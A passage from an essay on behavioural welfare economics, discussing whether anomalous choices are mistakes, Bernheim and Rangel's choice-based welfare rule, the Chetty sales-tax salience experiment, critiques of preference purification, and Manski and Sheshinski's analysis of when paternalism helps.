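Another result from the larger experiment is hard to explain if these choices simply express tastes. People who did the risky tasks after ten risk-free ones chose the certain sum only 66% of the time, and their common ratio effect was less than one point. A stable dislike of risk shouldn't weaken because someone has just done ten other tasks. Bernheim and colleagues mention fatigue and confusion between the two kinds of task as possible reasons. Either could be right, since people who did the risk-free tasks second got half of them wrong.

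### Imperfect information as a third category

Enke and Graeber suggest that many anomalies may be reasonable responses to imperfect information rather than mistakes or unusual preferences. A person may not know exactly how much she dislikes risk, just as she may not know exactly what a lamp is worth. If she allows for this doubt sensibly, her choices will differ from those she would make if she knew her true preferences, but they will still be reasonable given what she knows. Oprea and Woodford have a similar view of biases that come from imprecise perception.

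To show where the idea applies, Enke and Graeber describe two people. We can make them investors who are deciding how much of their savings to put in shares. Suppose that shares return 4 percentage points a year more than a savings account on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If an investor puts a fraction $s$ of her money in shares, her extra return after allowing for risk is roughly

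$$0.04\,s-\tfrac12\,\gamma\,(0.2)^2s^2,$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much she dislikes risk. This is highest when $s=1/\gamma$.

The first investor knows that her $\gamma$ is 2 but can't work out how much to put in shares. She puts in a quarter of her money when she should put in half. On savings of €100,000, this costs her the equivalent of €250 a year. The second investor can do the calculation but doesn't know whether her $\gamma$ is 2 or 4, and thinks them equally likely. She uses the average, 3, and puts a third of her money in shares. If her $\gamma$ is really 2, this costs her about €110 a year.

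Enke and Graeber say that the first investor's choice could clearly be improved, because someone with the same information could do the sum. They doubt that the second investor's choice could be. If she can't learn more about her own attitude to risk, even the most sophisticated planner with the same information would put a third of her money in shares.

However, Bernheim and colleagues give their planner full knowledge of the person's aims as well as the person's information about the options. If the second investor's $\gamma$ is really 2, that planner knows it and puts half the money in shares, so the choice is improvable. The two teams reach different answers because Enke and Graeber treat a person's knowledge of her own tastes as part of her information, while Bernheim and colleagues treat those tastes as facts the planner knows.

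Which is better depends on whether the second investor has a definite attitude to risk. If she has one but hasn't discovered it, a planner who knew it could help her, though there may be no real planner who could. If she has none, several levels of caution may suit her equally well, and no choice within that range could be improved. Bernheim and colleagues' list of reasons for doubt reflects this difference. They count not having thought carefully about one's aims as a sign that a choice could be better, but not the belief that there is more than one right way to think about those aims.

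The third category is therefore less of a new verdict than it seems. If the second investor's $\gamma$ is really 2, she has made an error by the full-information standard. The given-perception standard finds no error, provided we treat her sense of her own tastes as another imprecise perception. By the given-capacity standard, it also matters whether more reflection would have been worth the effort.

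The category also covers fewer anomalies than Enke and Graeber hope. The students in Khaw and colleagues' theory, like the first investor, know that they want more money and are unsure only which option offers more. Their choices could be called reasonable responses to imperfect information about which option is better, but so could the first investor's guess, and Enke and Graeber call her choice improvable. The same probably applies to the flatter valuations that Enke and Graeber found in 2023 when they wrote probabilities as algebra, since the algebra gives nobody a reason to be less sure of her tastes.

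In principle, we could tell the two investors apart by giving each a calculator that turns any value of $\gamma$ into a recommended fraction of her money to invest in shares. The first would type in 2 and put half her money in shares, while the second would learn nothing new and stay at a third. An economist could run a similar test in the laboratory by displaying the average payoff of every bet and seeing whether people become less cautious. Even if they did, she couldn't be sure that they had been miscalculating, because, as Bernheim and colleagues warn, people may take a displayed figure as a hint about what the experimenter wants.

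## Whether policy should serve the choices people would make with perfect perception

If people become less cautious when an economist shows them the average payoff of every bet, she has to decide whether to trust their earlier or later choices. Governments have the same problem when they decide how shops must display prices or which pension plans people may join. Behavioural welfare economics tries to solve it by inferring what is good for people from their choices, even when those choices conflict.

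### Discarding choices made under a misunderstanding

Economists usually say that A is better for someone than B if she chooses A when she could have either. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more careful rule, by which A is better only if she never chooses B when A is available. They separate the options themselves from "ancillary conditions", which may affect what she picks but should not matter to someone choosing on her behalf. The order of the items on a menu is an example. If $C(X,d)$ contains the options she is willing to choose from a set $X$ under condition $d$, then $x$ is better for her than $y$ when

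$$y\notin C(X,d)\quad\text{for every }(X,d)\text{ in }G\text{ in which both are available},$$

where $G$ is the collection of situations whose choices count. If she picks A from one menu and B from another, the rule doesn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rankings it does give never form a cycle like the one behind the money pump.

They would exclude from $G$ any situation in which the person was wrong about her options, for instance because she overlooked some of them or misjudged their consequences. Suppose a man chooses one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the choice he made when he heard both described. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody infers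 from this that they want to be hit by a car.

Bernheim and Rangel prefer evidence of the misunderstanding from outside the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew. They attribute the mistake to her understanding of the options, not to what she chose given that understanding, so they can discard a choice that was faultless by the given-perception standard. Discarding more of the conflicting choices lets them rank more options.

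### A tax that was not on the price tag

Most American shops add sales tax at the till, so the price on the shelf is lower than what the customer pays. *Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) tested whether shoppers allow for this. For three weeks in 2006, extra tags showing the price with the 7.375% tax included were put on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket. The tags did not change what customers paid, but sales fell by 2.2 units a week in each product category, or 7.6% from a base of 29, compared with untagged products and with two other shops.

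In these categories, a price rise of 1% reduces sales by about 1.59%. If shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely, the tags should have reduced sales by 1.59 × 7.375 = 11.7%. If they had been allowing for all of it, the tags should have made no difference. The share of the tax that they were already allowing for is therefore

$$\theta=1-\frac{7.6}{1.59\times7.375}\approx0.35.$$

The shoppers knew about the tax. When Chetty and colleagues questioned 91 customers, the median customer correctly said whether the tax applied for seven of eight products. Most didn't think of it while choosing. Chetty and colleagues therefore apply Bernheim and Rangel's method, discarding the choices people made without the tags and treating the choices they made with the tags as showing what they want.

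The experiment has weaknesses. The 750 new tags may have put some customers off, and when Chetty and colleagues repeated one version of the analysis on products, shops and weeks without new tags, about 7% of the comparisons showed a fall at least as large. They also studied beer sales across American states from 1970 to 2003. Taxes included in the shelf price reduced beer drinking much more than taxes added at the till, and the difference lasted for years. The estimate of $\theta$ from the beer data was only 0.06, so the evidence that people underreact is better than the evidence on how much they underreact.

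We can use the supermarket figures to work out what the inattention costs. Suppose that a group of shoppers would spend $1,000 on these products if there were no tax, and that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises:

| | Shoppers allow for the whole tax | Shoppers allow for 35% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in purchases, before tax | $117 | $41 |
| Tax revenue | $65.10 | $70.72 |
| Shoppers' loss from buying too much | $0 | $1.83 |

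The inattentive shoppers buy $76 more than they would if they noticed the whole tax. On average, they value the extra goods at about 2.4 cents per dollar less than they pay, for a total loss of $1.83. The loss to one shopper buying one deodorant is less than a cent, so she is right not to calculate the tax. Her choice is an error by the full-information standard but not by the given-capacity standard.

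The government gains $5.62 from the same inattention. If a dollar of revenue does as much good as a dollar kept by a shopper, the tags do more harm than good, even though they help shoppers choose what they want. Chetty and colleagues point out that the opposite can be true for large purchases. Someone who forgets the tax on a car may have to spend less on food, and that could do more harm than the extra revenue does good. So even when we know what people would choose with perfect perception, we still have to decide how much weight to give their interests relative to everyone else's.

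### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then reconstructing what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who correct the shell's errors expect to find preferences that stay the same in every context, but psychologists have not found an inner agent with such preferences.

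The objection is strongest when a person has not misperceived anything. Suppose a man takes cake when the canteen puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there. He sees both and knows what is in them. With unlimited attention and intelligence, he might conclude that the position is irrelevant, but that wouldn't determine which one he should want. If attention and mood help create his preference, we can't find his "true" preference by removing their influence. A planner who puts the fruit at the front because the man "really" prefers it is relying on her own opinion.

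*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents this as a choice between two principles. Economists can assume that what is good for a person doesn't vary with the context, or they can accept consumer sovereignty, which lets each person judge what is good for them. They can't do both if the man's own considered judgement changes with the layout of the counter.

Bernheim had answered part of this criticism before it appeared. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, he explains that he and Rangel define welfare directly by choice, without making assumptions about a person's underlying objectives. They would keep both of the man's choices and conclude that neither food is better for him. This avoids the need for an inner agent, but it gives no guidance in many of the cases that made economists want a new method, such as the disease problem, where people understand the numbers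 and still change their choice when the wording changes. Chetty and colleagues get a definite answer only by assuming that people choose correctly when they can see the full price.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also replied to Infante and colleagues. He questioned whether corrected preferences lack a psychological basis, and whether there is as little evidence about them as the critics say. On his view, preferences do not determine what is good for a person, but they are evidence of it when she is well informed and judges well. A planner then needs a reason to think that one choice was better informed than another, but does not need to assume a complete inner agent. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* similarly defends correcting preferences,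 by treating rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes and not as a reasoning process inside her. These replies avoid assuming an inner rational agent. But the man in the canteen could make his attitudes coherent by always taking cake or by always taking fruit, so coherence alone does not establish which choice policy should serve.

In *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention*, Chung, Doren and colleagues gave 160 people either a placebo or one of three drugs that affect attention, then asked them to choose among lotteries. Those who took reboxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels, chose more consistently than the placebo group. They picked a plainly worse option about 1.5 percentage points less often, and their attitude to risk did not detectably change. This is what we would expect if inattention had been obscuring stable preferences. But each group had only 40 people,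 so the experiment could have missed a moderate change in risk attitude, and the lotteries did not test whether preferences stay the same across contexts.

Sugden makes a different proposal in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes the book as an attempt to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics. Sugden looks for arrangements that individuals could each agree to, rather than advising a planner on how to make people better off. He thinks they can agree on having more opportunities. Someone's opportunities grow if she can still choose everything she could before, and something else as well. By this standard, the canteen serves its customer well if it offers both cake and fruit, and nobody has to find out what she really prefers or whether her preferences are stable.

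Sugden's criterion seems right for the canteen but incomplete for the supermarket. Taken literally, it gives no reason to want the tax tags, because the same products are on sale at the same final prices with or without them, so no one's opportunities change. Sugden could answer that an opportunity is worth little to someone who can't recognise it. But then he would have to ask what she would recognise if she saw more clearly, which is the question he hoped to avoid.

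### Helping someone who made no mistake

The objection about the inner agent is weaker when people depart from the ideal because they perceive imprecisely. A shopper who wants the coffee that costs less per gram already knows what she wants. An economist can identify that coffee by dividing each pack's price by its weight, without a theory of her true self.

A planner can improve a buyer's choices even when she makes no mistake, if the planner perceives value more accurately than she does. The woman who judges second-hand lamps by eye gains only about €32 from every 1,000 lamps she sees, even when she corrects her impressions properly. If an expert labelled each lamp with its true value, she would buy about 81 of them and gain about €183.

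She can also ignore the labels. She might want to pay €27 for a €20 lamp because it matches her curtains, and a planner who chose for her would not know that. In CHOICE's survey, unit prices in supermarkets helped more people find the best value, and shoppers can ignore those too.

Clearer information can still distort choices. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) ran an experiment in which he set how much each feature of an option was worth to participants, so he could tell when they gave a feature too much or too little weight. Telling them the value of a desirable feature made them pay much more attention to it, even if they already knew its value. A unit price might therefore make a shopper neglect the taste of the coffee, and the supermarket's extra tags might have made people overreact to the tax. If so, the choices they made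 with the tags were not the ones they would make with perfect perception either. Shops could reduce this risk by showing a single price that includes the tax, which gives customers nothing extra to notice.

### When fewer options help

Labels don't help everyone, so a government may consider removing bad options. Suppose some lamp buyers never learn to correct their impressions. They lose about €260 for every 1,000 lamps they see, while each careful buyer gains €32. If labels are impossible, banning the trade would do more good than harm as long as at least one buyer in nine is careless. Careful buyers, who don't need the protection, would lose their €32 gain.

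Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, study this trade-off in general. For a person whose best available option is worth $u^*$, the expected loss under a policy is

$$\sum_i\,[u^*-u(i)]\,P(i),$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability that she ends up with option $i$. A planner has to average this over everyone. Frequent mistakes may therefore matter little if each one costs little, as with the sales tax. Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists have done more to show that people make mistakes than to measure the damage. In the disease problem, for instance, every programme saves 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average loses nothing by switching.

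Whether a planner should impose one option depends on how much people's needs differ as well as on how well they choose. Suppose there are two pension plans, and each is worth €100 to the people it suits and nothing to the others. If plan A suits 60% of people, making everyone join it is worth €60 per person on average. Now let people choose, and assume that a share $\alpha$ of them pick the plan that suits them while the rest pick at random. Free choice is then worth

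$$100\,\alpha+50\,(1-\alpha),$$

which is more than €60 if $\alpha$ is above 20%. But if plan A suits 95% of people, $\alpha$ has to be above 90%. So restricting choice helps when people want similar things and choose badly, and harms them when they want different things and choose even moderately well.

With more than two options, it is harder to guess which ones to remove. In another of Manski and Sheshinski's examples, three customers live at different points along a street, and a planner decides which of three shops may open. Each customer wants to travel as little as possible but sometimes picks the wrong shop, according to the logit formula. The table shows the total cost of their journeys, measured by the square of the distance:

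| How often customers pick their nearest shop if all three are open | Only the middle shop open | Only the two outer shops open | All three open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | **3.25** | 3.82 | 3.63 |
| 60% | 3.25 | **1.80** | 2.10 |
| 82% | 3.25 | 1.46 | **1.39** |

When the customers choose almost at random, the planner should open only the middle shop. When they choose somewhat better, she should close that shop and open the other two. This is worse for the customer who lives next to the middle shop, but the other two no longer go there by mistake. When the customers choose well, all three shops should open. (These totals follow from the locations in the example. The paper gives different switching points, but its conclusion is also that the best set of options doesn't simply grow as people choose better.)

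### What the planner would have to know

A planner therefore needs to know what people want, how often they go wrong and how much their mistakes harm them. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that planners rarely know these things. People differ in their biases, one bias may offset another, and people find their own ways to compensate. A shopper who knows that she forgets the tax may carry less cash, and a planner who doesn't know this could try to correct a mistake she has already dealt with.

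Manski and Sheshinski reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that in a large trial, treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%. A planner who requires A will cure 60%. If patients and their doctors choose for themselves, the trial implies only that between 10% and 100% will be cured. The two cure rates add up to 110%, so at least 10% of patients would recover whichever treatment they received. If exactly 10% would, each of the other 90% would recover with only one of the treatments, and they might all choose the right one or all choose the wrong one.

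In the 2024 version of the paper, Manski and Sheshinski suggest that a planner in this position could use the minimax-regret rule, which selects the policy whose worst-case shortfall from the best result is smallest. Requiring A might cure 40 percentage points fewer patients than free choice, and free choice might cure 50 points fewer than requiring A, so under this rule the planner would require A. But the worst case for free choice is far-fetched, because people would have to choose the wrong treatment every time. If we assume that they do at least as well as by tossing a coin, free choice cures at least 55% of patients. That is at most 5 points fewer than requiring A would cure, so the planner would allow free choice.

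Manski and Sheshinski prove that people do at least as well as they would by choosing at random if their errors don't systematically favour any option. Late noise of the kind in the logit formula meets this condition, but the early noise in Khaw and colleagues' theory need not. A student who refuses slightly favourable bets more than half the time would earn more, on average, by tossing a coin. A planner would therefore have to know where the noise comes from, which researchers still dispute.

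The planner may also know less than the people she wants to help. Some American guidelines recommend closer monitoring for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%, according to a standard formula. The formula includes how many of a woman's close relatives have had the disease, but not how old they were when they developed it, which her doctor can ask. Psychologists have found that formulas usually predict better than clinicians, even when the clinicians have extra information, which seems a good reason to make doctors follow the guidelines.

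Manski and Sheshinski think this evidence is not enough, because a doctor can misjudge a risk and still choose the right treatment. Suppose the right threshold for closer monitoring is 1.7%. A doctor who thinks a patient's risk is 10% when it is 5% will still correctly recommend closer monitoring. One who thinks it is 1.5% when it is 2% will make the wrong recommendation, but the patient loses little, because the two options are almost equally good so near the threshold. To decide whether the guidelines should bind doctors, a planner would need to know how often doctors' errors change their recommendations and how much harm results, not just how inaccurate their estimates are.
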